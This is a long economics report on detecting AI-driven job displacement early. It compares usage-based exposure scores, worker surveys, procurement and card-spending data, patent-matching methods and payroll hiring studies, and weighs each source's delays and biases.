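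The share of automated use depends on how people reach the model. In its first Economic Index, from February 2025, Anthropic classed 43% of use as automated. By September 2025, it put the share at about half in its chat product but 77% among businesses using its API, which lets a firm's own software send work to the model. API use is closer to the installed systems that replace labour. But Anthropic's figures include only API traffic sent directly to it, so a call centre that buys Claude through another company's cloud service may not appear in them.

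Products also change the way people do the same work. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of conversation in Anthropic's chat product but a single human prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent. A rise in automated use can therefore come from a new product, without any change in which jobs use AI. Anthropic had to change its methods because chat records no longer capture how people use its models. It now samples records continuously and publishes monthly totals, whereas earlier reports sampled single weeks. The new method suits a warning system much better, as long as the people running the system don't mistake the switch for a change in use.

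A model can be used for a task without doing it well. In January 2026, Anthropic published another version of job coverage that weighted each task by Claude's success rate and by the task's importance to the job. If Claude succeeded at 90% of the claims clerk's data entry and 60% of the letters, multiplying each part of the observed exposure score by its success rate would lower the total from 0.55 to 0.45. Data entry keyers still scored highly on Anthropic's success-weighted measure.

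### What the March report found

Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives came second, because their main tasks increasingly appeared in API traffic, and data entry keyers scored 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, were in occupations that scored zero. A task counts as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most programmers don't, so the 75% score does not mean that AI did three-quarters of programmers' work.

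Across computer and mathematical occupations, observed exposure was 33%, compared with 94% for what language models could do in theory. Anthropic attributes such gaps to legal limits, missing software, the need for human checks and weaknesses in the models. Part of the gap comes from the method. If people used Claude for every task but only as an assistant, observed exposure would be only 50%. The records also leave out work done with ChatGPT, Copilot and other companies' models.

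Massenkoff and McCrory used the US government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those who scored zero for exposure. The gap between the groups had widened slightly since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but by an amount indistinguishable from zero. Their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, which in a workforce of roughly 160 million is about 400,000 people in the most exposed quarter. If 15% of the country's customer service agents lost their jobs, about 420,000 people would be out of work. The method might just detect that if all of them stayed unemployed, but would probably miss it if half quickly found other work or stopped looking.

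The report's main sign of harm concerns workers aged 22 to 25. About 2% of them started a new job in a less exposed occupation each month, and this rate held steady. The rate at which they started jobs in the most exposed occupations averaged 14% lower than in 2022, a fall that was barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 had no such fall. Some of the young people not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school. The chart of these results first appeared with the two groups' labels reversed, according to TechInformed, and Anthropic corrected it three days later. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

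For every 10 points of observed exposure, an occupation's officially projected growth between 2024 and 2034 was 0.6 percentage points lower. Theoretical scores alone had no such relationship. This is a weak test because it compares one forecast with another, and the official projections have missed most steep declines. Nobody can yet check observed exposure against a decade of actual job losses.

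The report's greatest weakness for a warning system is that it provides only a single snapshot. An occupation that has scored 60% for two years may be less urgent than one that has gone from 10% to 40% in six months. The newest records were also more than three months old when the report came out. Both problems are easier to fix now that Anthropic publishes monthly data.

### Copilot scores and worker surveys

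In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built a similar measure from 200,000 anonymised conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's public chatbot. They identified the work activities in each conversation, measured how successfully and how broadly AI did them, and linked the activities to occupations to produce an applicability score between 0 and 1. Unlike observed exposure, this score takes account of success, but it does not give automated use extra weight. The conversations date from 2024, before most AI agents, so the score would miss much of the work that firms have since automated.

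Surveys can show what share of an occupation uses AI, which company records cannot do because people who don't use it leave no records. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey that matches the US workforce in age, education, occupation and other characteristics. Respondents give their occupation, see its ten most important tasks in O*NET, and say which ones they do and which they regularly use AI for. Nearly 14,000 workers took part in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026.

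The share of US workers who use AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's research summary *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found a share in the mid-to-high 30s at the end of 2025. The average worker they surveyed saw a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. Workers who did and didn't use AI gave similar answers, so these fears seem a poor guide to which jobs are at risk.

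Bick and colleagues describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but the highest rate for any single task is 61% of the people who do it, for reading documents to gather technical information. A high observed exposure score therefore doesn't mean that all workers in an occupation use AI for the covered tasks. If only 40% of clerks like the one in the table did so, and the rest used no AI, the average across all the clerks would be 0.22 instead of 0.55.

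AI use in the survey also differed from what some theoretical exposure scores predicted. Those scores implied that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 17% did. The St. Louis Fed points to sensitive records as a barrier. Special education teachers and office machine repairers used AI about twice as much as predicted. Depending on the score, exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use between occupations.

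Using AI for a task does not necessarily save much time. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that respondents' time on tasks fell by an average of 1.9% across 156 tasks. The saving was 11.8% for problem-solving and data analysis. AI use was associated with more time spent on ten tasks, mainly physical coordination and dealing with customer complaints. The finding on complaints is a good reason to ask employers for handling times before raising an alarm about customer service, which ranks second on observed exposure.

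Surveys of firms are harder to compare over time. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* describes how the share of firms reporting current and expected AI use rose sharply when the US Census Bureau changed its questions. A monitor who treated the two versions as one series would have mistaken a change in the questionnaire for a jump in adoption. A survey agency can avoid this by asking some firms the old questions and others the new ones for at least one round.

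### Whose work the records cover

The main objection to observed exposure is that Anthropic's customers are not representative of workers. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares each occupation's share of conversations with its share of jobs. Computer and mathematical occupations hold 3.4% of US jobs but account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of conversations in its business channel. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations.

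To test how much this matters, Yin and Ogut estimated the link between exposure and US employment after 2022 using ten versions of exposure, built from different Claude and Copilot records. Higher exposure was associated with lower employment in all ten, but the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. They also rebuilt Anthropic's score separately from consumer and business records. Higher exposure was associated with lower employment in the consumer version and with higher employment in the business version, though the business result could be due to chance.

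When the records were adjusted so that each occupation counted according to its share of jobs, the drop in employment for a typical step up in exposure shrank from 0.14 percentage points to 0.01 with Anthropic's score, and from 0.19 to 0.11 with Copilot's. The link between Anthropic's score and the official growth forecasts also weakened by 45%. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers moved to the top of the exposure ranking. In a hypothetical $10 billion retraining programme based on the unadjusted ranking, 39% of the money went to occupations that did not count as exposed after the adjustment.

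The objection is even more serious when the scores are tracked over time. Between the first and fifth releases of the Claude data, 14 months apart, 42% of occupations changed quartile in the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut think this mainly reflects changes in who used Claude, because the period included the launch of Claude Code and a large expansion in business customers. A new product could therefore set off a false alarm for every occupation whose workers adopt it.

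Bick and colleagues also point out that the software that sorts conversations usually has no information on the user's occupation, so it tends to choose generic tasks. This problem would remain even if every worker used Claude. The software assigned more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to editing written materials, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations that together employ 2.4% of workers. It may assign both a lawyer revising a contract and a scientist revising a paper to that task. Measures of task use from Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and the worker survey correlate weakly, at below 0.4 for every pair.

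Anthropic reports that computer and mathematical workers made up about 30% of the respondents to its own survey, compared with 4% of US employment. Respondents in occupations with higher observed exposure tended to give higher estimates of how much of their work AI could do, which suggests that the exposure measure captures something real. But the respondents were all Claude users, so their answers can't show whether the measure holds for other workers. The rankings were stable under different weights, but this can't show it either, because every version used records from the same customers.

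The minimum level of use is a better defence. Yin and Ogut describe Anthropic's measure as weighting tasks by their share of conversations, but Anthropic's report describes a cut-off. Once a programming task passes the cut-off, it counts as covered only once, even if programmers have thousands more conversations about it. The mix of customers matters mainly for tasks near the cut-off, such as a task AI could do for cashiers but few cashiers bring to Claude. In Yin and Ogut's version, customer service representatives rise by 145 places after the adjustment, but they were already second in Anthropic's published ranking. The two versions cannot be the same, so the effect on Anthropic's own score may be smaller than the paper suggests.

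The adjustment may also remove too much. Food preparation workers may be rare in the Claude records because they use another company's AI, which would be a distortion, or because they hardly use AI at all, which a monitor would want to know. The adjustment treats both cases the same way. Yin and Ogut themselves find that occupations with more than their share of conversations also tend to report more AI use in the worker survey. The objection is still a good reason not to use one company's score as a national measure of exposure, but the records can still help to spot new kinds of automated work.

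The survey avoids the problem of self-selected customers but is too small to follow a single occupation. Customer service agents are nearly 2% of US workers, so each quarterly round probably includes about 60 of them. With 60 people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and a rise in AI use from 40% to 50% could easily be chance. Surveying 1,000 agents would cut the margin to about 3 points. Bick and colleagues paid $5.50 per completed response. Even if finding 1,000 agents raised that price several times over, a government could afford to run the survey every quarter for each occupation near the top of its watch list.

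## Reading procurement, spending and patents

Firms pay for most of the AI they install, and those payments leave records even when firms don't answer surveys. Patents record inventions, sometimes years before anyone sells the product. Neither kind of record describes jobs, so a monitor has to work out which purchases replace people's work and which inventions could do so.

### Public contracts and inventories

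Governments buy a lot of the office work that AI may take over, such as call handling, translation, transcription and claims processing. Many publish their contracts. The United States does so on USAspending.gov, and the European Union publishes larger tenders in its Tenders Electronic Daily database. The useful fields are the buyer, the supplier, the service category, the description, the value, the start and end dates, and any later changes to the contract.

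Searching for outsourced services first works better than starting with "AI", which mostly returns research, consultancy and ordinary software marketed as AI. Call-centre contracts, for example, show which buyers have work that could be automated. The monitor can then check whether each buyer has bought software for the same work, and what happens when the call-centre contract comes up for renewal.

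The pricing unit helps distinguish systems bought to replace work from those bought for general use. A general licence is usually priced per user and covers many departments. A system meant to replace an outsourced service is more likely to be priced per enquiry resolved or page translated, and the tender may include the expected volume.

Suppose a city pays a contractor $2 million a year to answer calls and then buys an AI system for $300,000. A year later it renews the AI system and cuts the call-centre contract to $1.2 million. If the contractor charges $50,000 a year per agent, the cut equals the work of 16 agents. A monitor who saw only the first order for the AI system would know just that the city had spent $300,000. By the time it renewed, the city had seen the error rates and the bills and still wanted the system. Some contracts renew automatically, so a renewal for a larger volume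 is better evidence than one on the same terms.

Cities also cut call-centre contracts when budgets are tight or when they bring the work in-house, so the monitor needs a comparison group. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 18 of the 40 public bodies that renewed an AI system (45%) cut their call-centre spending by at least a fifth, compared with 14 of the 140 that never bought one (10%). Budget pressure shared by all the bodies would not explain a gap that large, but those that wanted to cut costs may also have been more inclined to buy AI.

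US federal agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, which list each system's purpose and stage of development. Comparing two years' inventories shows which pilots the agency put into operation and which it dropped. The monitor can then look up the same agency's service contracts. Because the inventories are annual and leave out national security systems, they are better for checking a signal than for finding one. Tender notices are faster, since buyers often publish them months before the new service begins. Someone monitoring these notices on behalf of a contractor's staff could give them some warning.

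### Card and invoice data

Private firms rarely publish their contracts, but payment companies can see what those firms buy. The best-known index, from the corporate card and bill-payment company Ramp (2026), tracks AI purchases by more than 85,000 American businesses every month. In September 2026, 55.9% of them paid for AI, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier. The share was 80% in the information sector, 74% in finance and insurance, and 33% in hotels and restaurants.

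Ramp identifies AI purchases from the merchant's name and the line items on receipts and bills. The line items matter because a payment to OpenAI could be for chat subscriptions or for an automated system that runs all day. Ramp's index now separates subscriptions, coding agents, and payments for tokens and APIs (*How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, 2026). Tokens are the small pieces of text that suppliers count to measure use of a model. As with Anthropic's usage records, the API figures are the most relevant to replacement.

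The adoption rate doesn't show how much firms spend on AI, which varies enormously. In September the median firm that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month, while the top 1% spent a median of $9,568. Spending per employee, broken down by sector and product type, is a much better series to follow than the number of adopters.

Even that series can mislead when prices change. In the four weeks to late October 2026, token spending among a sample of Ramp's customers rose by 8.9% while their token use rose by 37.1%, so anyone tracking only spending would have missed most of the growth in use.

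The index also misses free tools, and work that employees do on personal AI accounts. It assigns each purchase to the buyer's sector, so a bank's payment for tokens could be for its call centre or its programmers. A payments company could partly solve this by looking at the firm's other bills. For each sector, it could count the firms that kept up their API spending for a year, and report how much those firms' payments to call centres, translation agencies and temporary staff changed.

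### When AI replaces freelancers

In a February post, Ramp (2026) argues that freelancers are the easiest workers to replace, because a client can let a contract lapse without paying severance. Clients also tend to hire them for a single well-defined task, such as a logo or a blog post.

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, followed firms that had bought work through marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later.

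These totals don't show that AI caused the cuts, because every firm in the sample was buying freelance work at the start and some would have stopped whether or not they used AI. To address this, Stevens compared firms by the share of their budget that went to freelancers before ChatGPT. By late 2025, the most dependent group had cut the marketplaces' share of its spending by 15 percentage points and raised AI's share by 0.8 points, both relative to the least dependent group. Stevens estimates that the most dependent firms spent an extra $0.03 on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance work, and that the next most dependent group spent an extra $0.30.

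The $0.03 figure is imprecise. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents, and the paper's claim of a 20- to 25-fold saving implies four or five. None of these figures includes the time employees spend writing instructions and checking results. A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the most dependent firms were already spending unusually heavily on freelancers in late 2021, and firms selected when their spending is high tend to spend less afterwards. Stevens acknowledges the earlier difference but points out that the later fall in spending was much larger and lasted.

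Other evidence makes substitution more believable. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) cites a study in which freelance job postings for writing and programming fell by about 21%. Stevens summarises another in which demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for work such as building chatbots held steady or grew. A general slump in freelancing would not produce that pattern.

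A monitor should follow payments to contractors as well as payments for AI, because the same AI spending could go with very different cuts in freelance work. At the higher ratio, $0.30 of AI spending per dollar of freelance work cut, $10,000 of new AI spending would go with a cut of about $33,000. At the lower ratio, $0.03, it would go with a cut of about $333,000.

The timing is encouraging for an early-warning system. Spending on AI suppliers was growing by late 2022, but total spending on the freelance marketplaces did not start to shrink until about the third quarter of 2024, although their share of spending had been falling for some time by then. For freelancers, a fall in clients' spending is already a loss of work, so it could be an early warning only for others, such as employees who do similar tasks. Nobody has yet tested whether cuts to freelance writing, for example, come before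 cuts to salaried writing jobs.

### AI spending and firms' own staff

For salaried staff, the best spending data so far suggest the opposite. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked Ramp's payments to employment histories from online professional profiles for 21,559 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months, which screens out one-off experiments. They grouped adopters by AI spending per employee in those first three months and compared each group with firms that adopted later and had similar spending per employee.

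Over the two years after adoption, the heaviest-spending third had about 10% more staff and 12% more entry-level staff than the comparison firms. Their customer service staff grew by about 6%. The other two-thirds showed no detectable change. This suggests that high AI spending is not by itself a warning of job losses.

AI probably did not cause the growth. Steele and Cruz find the increase suspiciously large for such small spending. The heavy spenders had an average of 27 employees and paid about $34 per employee per month, or roughly $11,000 a year per firm. Three extra employees at the firms' average salary would cost over $370,000 a year. A growing start-up probably buys AI and hires people because it has money and customers. In 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, the heavy spenders' staff numbers already differed significantly from the comparison group's, when chance alone would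 usually produce none or one such month.

Small Danish firms that adopted AI, by contrast, fell behind their earlier employment trend. The American heavy spenders were also small, but many were technology companies, and their employment growth was statistically significant only in the information sector. A monitor should therefore compare AI spending with employment within one sector at a time. The American study also includes only a firm's own employees, so a firm that dropped its freelancers and hired two salespeople would appear to have grown.

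### Matching patents to tasks

A patent application describes an invention in enough detail for a reader to guess whose work it could do. The economist Michael Webb, then at Stanford, used such descriptions to measure jobs' exposure to AI. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, he extracted 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 AI patents.

The method has four steps. Webb first picked out AI patents by searching for terms such as "neural network". A program then found each verb in the patents' titles and the noun it acts on, so a title about classifying documents gives the pair "classify, document". The program counted how often each pair occurred, treating nouns with similar meanings as one. Finally, it extracted pairs from O*NET's task descriptions in the same way and gave each pair the frequency it had in the patents. An occupation's score is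 the average of these frequencies, with important tasks counting for more:

exposure = sum of (task weight × pair frequency) / sum of task weights

Suppose an office clerk has two tasks. One has a weight of 3 and gives the pair "classify, document", which makes up 0.4% of all pairs in AI patents. The other has a weight of 1 and gives "greet, visitor", which never appears in those patents. The clerk's score is the weighted average, 3 × 0.4% divided by 4, or 0.3%. The score means little by itself, so Webb ranked occupations by it.

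Like other exposure scores, the ranking does not separate tools that help a clerk from systems that replace one. A problem specific to this ranking is that a patent and a job task may share a verb and noun but describe quite different work. By 2020 nearly every occupation had some exposure to AI patents, according to RAND (2023), so a match alone provides almost no information. Steele and Cruz compared Webb's measure with several others and found that they differed markedly in which jobs they identified as exposed.

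For a warning system, changes in the ranking matter more than any single ranking. Analysts could repeat the calculation on each year's new patents and look for occupations whose matches suddenly multiply. To decide which patents deserve attention, they could draw on newer work. Kim, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, scored 3,237 US AI patents for how disruptive they were before linking them to job tasks. But those patents run only from 2015 to 2022, so they cover almost none of the period since ChatGPT's release.

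### From patents to workers' earnings

In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) also checked what happened to the workers. The method in the November 2025 revision separates patents that threaten an occupation's routine tasks from those that relate to its other tasks.

Researchers had GPT-4 label every task in an older government dictionary of occupations as routine or non-routine, and it labeled 62% routine. They assumed that technology tends to replace people in routine tasks and assist them in the rest. They then selected breakthrough patents, defined as the top 10% by a score that is high when a patent's text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

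To compare a patent with an occupation, they turned each text into a list of numbers that represents the meaning of its words, giving more weight to distinctive words. They measured how closely the two lists pointed in the same direction, set the weakest 80% of matches to zero, and rescaled the rest from 0 to 1. A worker's exposure to labour-saving technology in a given year is then:

exposure = routine share of tasks × log(1 + sum of similarity scores)

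The sum covers the breakthrough patents issued that year to firms in the worker's industry. If 60% of a claims clerk's tasks are routine and the similarity scores add up to 1, the exposure is 0.6 × log 2, or 0.42. If a wave of patents raises the sum to 3, the exposure rises to 0.83. Unlike Webb's ranking, the measure changes every year and differs between industries, so a clerk in insurance can be more exposed than a clerk in retail.

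Kogan and colleagues linked this measure to US social security earnings records, using 2.8 million yearly observations of workers between 1981 and 2016. Among workers of similar age and past earnings, those at the 90th percentile of labour-saving exposure earned 2.2% to 2.9% less over the next five years than those at the median. More than half of that gap came from workers who changed employer and took a large pay cut, probably because they had lost their jobs. In a separate analysis of census data, employment in the exposed jobs was 2.7% to 3.9% lower after ten years.

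These losses are real but slow. A 3.9% fall over ten years is about 0.4% a year, far too little to trigger an alarm set for employment 15% below trend within 12 months. An average can hide abrupt cases, but even where the effect was large, it built up gradually. Patents related to the routine work of order clerks surged in the 1990s as online shopping grew, and the clerks' hourly wages then fell by about 20% relative to other clerical jobs. Kogan and colleagues note that their exposure measure shows no clear breaks marking the arrival of a particular technology.

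The study's method also does not work in real time. It dates patents by the year of issue and counts a patent as a breakthrough based on its influence on patents from the following five years. A monitor could not identify a patent issued today as a breakthrough until late 2031.

### Why another study found job growth

Mann and Püttmann (2023), in *Benign Effects of Automation*, reached a much more positive result. They labelled 560 US patents by hand according to whether each described a device or program that works on its own, then trained an algorithm to label all 5 million patents granted between 1976 and 2014. The algorithm's labels matched human judgement for 77% of patents outside its training data. The share of patents it classed as automation rose from 23% to 59% over the period.

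They linked the patents to industries using Canadian patent officers' records of each invention's probable users. They then estimated how exposed each of 722 local labour markets was from its mix of industries. An increase of one unit on their scale, roughly a rise from 23 to 29 new automation patents a year in an area with evenly balanced industries, raised the share of adults in work by 0.36 percentage points over five years. All of the gain was in services and other work outside manufacturing. The effect weakened after the mid-1990s, and manufacturing jobs fell significantly in the 2000s.

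The two findings are compatible because the studies measure different people. Kogan and colleagues compare exposed workers with similar workers elsewhere, while Mann and Püttmann count everyone employed in an area, including people in new jobs. As Liu and Papanikolaou (2025) explain, a technology can replace labour in some tasks and still raise productivity enough to create work in others. A claims clerk may lose her job while her town gains jobs for nurses and programmers. A system meant to warn the clerk should use Kogan and colleagues' approach, since total local employment could rise even as her occupation collapses.

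Mann and Püttmann's data are also of limited use for tracking office work, because their method assigned 79% of automation patents to manufacturing and very few to finance or retail, two sectors where generative AI is spreading.

### Lead time, coverage and delay

Inventors apply for patents before their products reach customers, but patent offices publish most applications only 18 months after filing, and in the United States a grant typically takes two years or more. An application filed on the day ChatGPT came out, 30 November 2022, would normally have stayed secret until the end of May 2024. In Stevens's data, total spending on freelancers began to shrink at most four months after that, and payments to AI companies had by then been visible for well over a year.

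| | Contracts and spending | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before an analyst can see the record | Weeks for card data, longer for some contracts | 18 months for most applications |
| Position before job losses | After firms start buying | Often before there is a product |
| Best coverage | Public bodies, and firms that use the payments company | Machinery, electronics and computing |
| Worst coverage | Free tools, and AI bundled into other software | Office work and services |
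| Main unknown | Whether staff use what the firm bought | Whether anyone buys the invention |

The delay before a patent becomes public matters less for physical automation, because a warehouse robot may take years to go from patent to widespread use. But a software company can release a new system to thousands of firms within weeks, so a purchase record may be public before the patent is.

### Secrecy, blocking and unused licences

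Much of the AI that could replace office workers will never appear in a patent. A firm that connects a general model to its claims system and writes good instructions for the model has probably invented nothing patentable. Other firms keep their methods as trade secrets. US applicants who do not seek protection abroad can ask the patent office to keep an application unpublished until it grants the patent.

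Many patents lead to no product. Companies take out some of them to stop competitors from using an idea or to defend themselves in lawsuits. Mann and Püttmann cite Japanese figures in which 40% of patents in chemicals and 30% in drugs served to block other firms. If such patents surged in AI, a simple patent count would produce false alarms.

A surge in patents can also have causes other than technical advances. Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues (2021), in *Induced Automation*, found that higher wages for low-skilled workers led firms to patent more automation. The same wages might push employers to move work abroad, so jobs could disappear after a surge in patents without the inventions being the cause. It helps to check who owns the patents. Corrocher, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Innovation and the Labor Market*, found that companies that use labour-saving technology, such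 as Boeing, hold patents on it, as do the companies that supply it. A patent held by a large employer is better evidence of a plan to automate its own work than one held by a university.

Spending has the opposite problem, because a firm may pay for AI without anyone changing how they work. A firm can buy 5,000 licences and find a year later that only a few hundred people use them. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, complain that analysts take firms' AI spending at face value without checking it against use. The experts at the workshop they describe left spending out of their four top-priority indicators, which included junior vacancies and AI adoption by occupation. Token bills are better evidence of use than licence bills, because a firm pays for tokens only when a system runs. In public contracts, buyers often withhold unit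 prices and volumes at the supplier's request.

### The record with generative AI

Neither source has yet predicted displacement by generative AI. Stevens's study comes closest because it follows the same firms as they buy AI and stop paying freelancers. But it examined past cuts in one kind of work and did not use early AI spending to forecast which firms would cut later. In the spending study of salaried staff, treating high AI spending as a sign of coming layoffs would have produced false alarms.

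The patent evidence is older and weaker as an early warning of automation by AI. Kogan and colleagues' earnings data end in 2016 and Mann and Püttmann's patent data end in 2014, before language models could do useful office work. Kogan and colleagues also assume that machines replace people mainly in routine tasks, an assumption that may not hold for systems that write and program.

Spending data is worth more of a monitoring budget than patents are. A government already has its contract records, and could start by comparing its purchases of AI with its payments for call centres and translation. Patents are worth checking yearly for occupations that depend on machinery, but in office work, a monitor relying on them would probably learn about a new system only after firms had bought it.

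## Reading hiring data

A firm that needs fewer people because of AI usually cuts hiring before it dismisses anyone. Dismissals can lead to severance pay, lawsuits and anxiety among the remaining staff, while a hiring freeze costs little and the firm can quickly lift it if the AI works less well than expected.

### How a firm shrinks without layoffs

A firm with 1,000 employees that loses 200 a year has to hire 200 people a year to stay the same size. If it halves its hiring to 100, it shrinks by 10% in a year without laying anyone off.

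Turnover limits how fast a firm can shrink by not hiring. Under a complete hiring freeze, a firm that loses 20% of its staff a year would shrink by only 20% in a year, and one that loses 5% would shrink by only 5%. A firm with low turnover that wants to cut faster has to dismiss people, so hiring data probably give more notice in call centres than in occupations where people stay for decades.

A hiring cut affects young workers first. Suppose the firm has 100 employees aged 22 to 25. Each year about 25 turn 26 and another 25 leave, so it must hire 50 people of that age to keep the number steady. If it hires only 25, the group shrinks by a quarter in a year, while the whole firm shrinks by a tenth. The number of young workers is therefore a sensitive measure of hiring, but it falls in the same way whatever caused the cut.

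Hiring can be weak for reasons unrelated to AI. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, in which firms create few vacancies and young people, who depend on them, suffer first. In Canada, the economic research centre CSLS (2026) attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring and the rest to job separations. Employment among Canadian teenagers, few of whom do the office work most exposed to AI, is near its lowest in fifty years, excluding the pandemic. But the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in youth unemployment in the bank's district to AI's effect on demand for workers. To find AI's part in a slowdown, a monitor has to compare occupations that differ in exposure to AI.

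### Vacancies, payrolls and career profiles

Three kinds of record show hiring in single occupations faster than most official statistics do.

| | Vacancies | Payroll records | Online career profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they count | Jobs that employers advertise | People whom employers pay | Jobs that people list |
| Typical delay | Days | Weeks | Months, since many people update late |
| Best coverage | Jobs filled through public advertisements | Clients of the payroll company | Professionals, in many countries |
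| Main bias | Some advertisements lead to no hire | Larger and older firms | People without profiles, and vague job titles |

Job postings are the quickest hiring data to show a change. The job site Indeed publishes an index of US postings as a seven-day average, so a sharp fall shows up within a week or two. But postings record only employers' stated intent to hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs that they are less committed to filling. If so, postings could hold steady while hiring fell.

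Payroll records avoid this problem because they show who was paid. But the payroll company's clients are not a random sample of employers. The records also depend on job titles, which are missing for about 30% of the workers in the Stanford study discussed below. The researchers filled in some of the missing titles from the same worker's records in other months.

Career profiles from sites such as LinkedIn show people's moves between employers and countries, which payroll records rarely do. However, the newest data are incomplete, which can make hiring look worse than it is. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10 million profiles. Graduates whose first jobs were highly exposed to AI had always found them faster than their classmates, but those who graduated in 2023 and 2024 seemed to take longer. This apparent reversal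 arose because the records for recent classes covered a shorter period. When the researchers counted only jobs that started within 12 months of graduation, the 2023 graduates were again faster.

The choice of data source can also change the explanation. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using profiles and postings, found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and weak hiring of juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data and found that the link remained. A monitor should use vacancies to spot a change quickly and payroll records to confirm it, and should be suspicious if only one changes.

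### The Stanford payroll study

ADP is the largest payroll company in the United States, and its clients employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a sample of its records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. Their August 2026 revision includes data through June 2026 and sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, based on ratings GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues.

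Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide displacement. Employment at the sampled firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% from its 2022 level in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as it did in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

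An 11% fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI barely shows in national totals because the group is small. Workers of that age made up 7.4% of employment in the sample in 2022, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. The fall therefore removes less than half a percent of all jobs.

The gap came from hiring. After 2022, hiring of young people into exposed occupations fell further behind hiring into other occupations. Anthropic also found that young Americans now start fewer jobs in exposed occupations. Young workers left or lost jobs less often than before in both groups, and the drop was at least as large in the exposed occupations.

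The losses were concentrated in occupations with more automated use in Anthropic's records. An occupation one standard deviation higher on automated use had about 10% weaker employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25, 4% weaker growth among those aged 26 to 30, and a smaller difference among older workers. Assisted use had no significant effect among the young and was associated with about 2% stronger growth among workers aged 41 to 49. A general hiring slump would not obviously produce this pattern, but the usage scores reflect only how Anthropic's customers use AI.

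Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed occupations. The data leave out bonuses and shares, which may have changed, but so far a monitor tracking salaries would have missed the development.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now publishes the main series every month with ADP on the Canaries Dashboard. The dashboard covers more than 730 occupations and has separate charts for a few, including customer service representatives. Employment in that occupation has fallen noticeably for the two youngest age groups and grown for the rest.

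Readers can easily misjudge how fast the gap is growing if they compare the headline figures from successive versions of the study, which were 13%, then 16%, and now 19%. The first two came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, and the third is the simpler comparison above. On that measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by 4 points in 11 months, or a little over a third of a point a month. Fortune (2026) reported about half a point a month. When the operators of a monitor change its main measure, they should recalculate the old figures and publish them next to the new ones.

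### Trends that began before ChatGPT

The main objection to an AI explanation is that exposed occupations were already declining. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two Google economists, call the timeline implausible. Almost half of the change in young people's employment in the earlier Stanford data had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. Few firms could have reorganised their work around a new tool that quickly.

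Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that the trends began earlier, and they measured them. During the pandemic, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, peaking around mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic rise, returning relative employment roughly to its 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022. The remaining 17 took it below that level. The decline continued for more than three years after late 2022, when it should have stopped if it were only a correction after the pandemic.

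This is a good reply to the claim that the pandemic explains everything, but it doesn't show what caused the first part of the later fall. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, in the model with the broadest set of controls, the decline is statistically significant only from 2024, and that factors other than AI probably drove the earlier losses. The 19% gap is measured from November 2022, so it includes more than a year of losses that the Lab mostly attributes to those other factors. For a warning system, the change since early 2024 would be a better headline number.

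### Education and the national surveys

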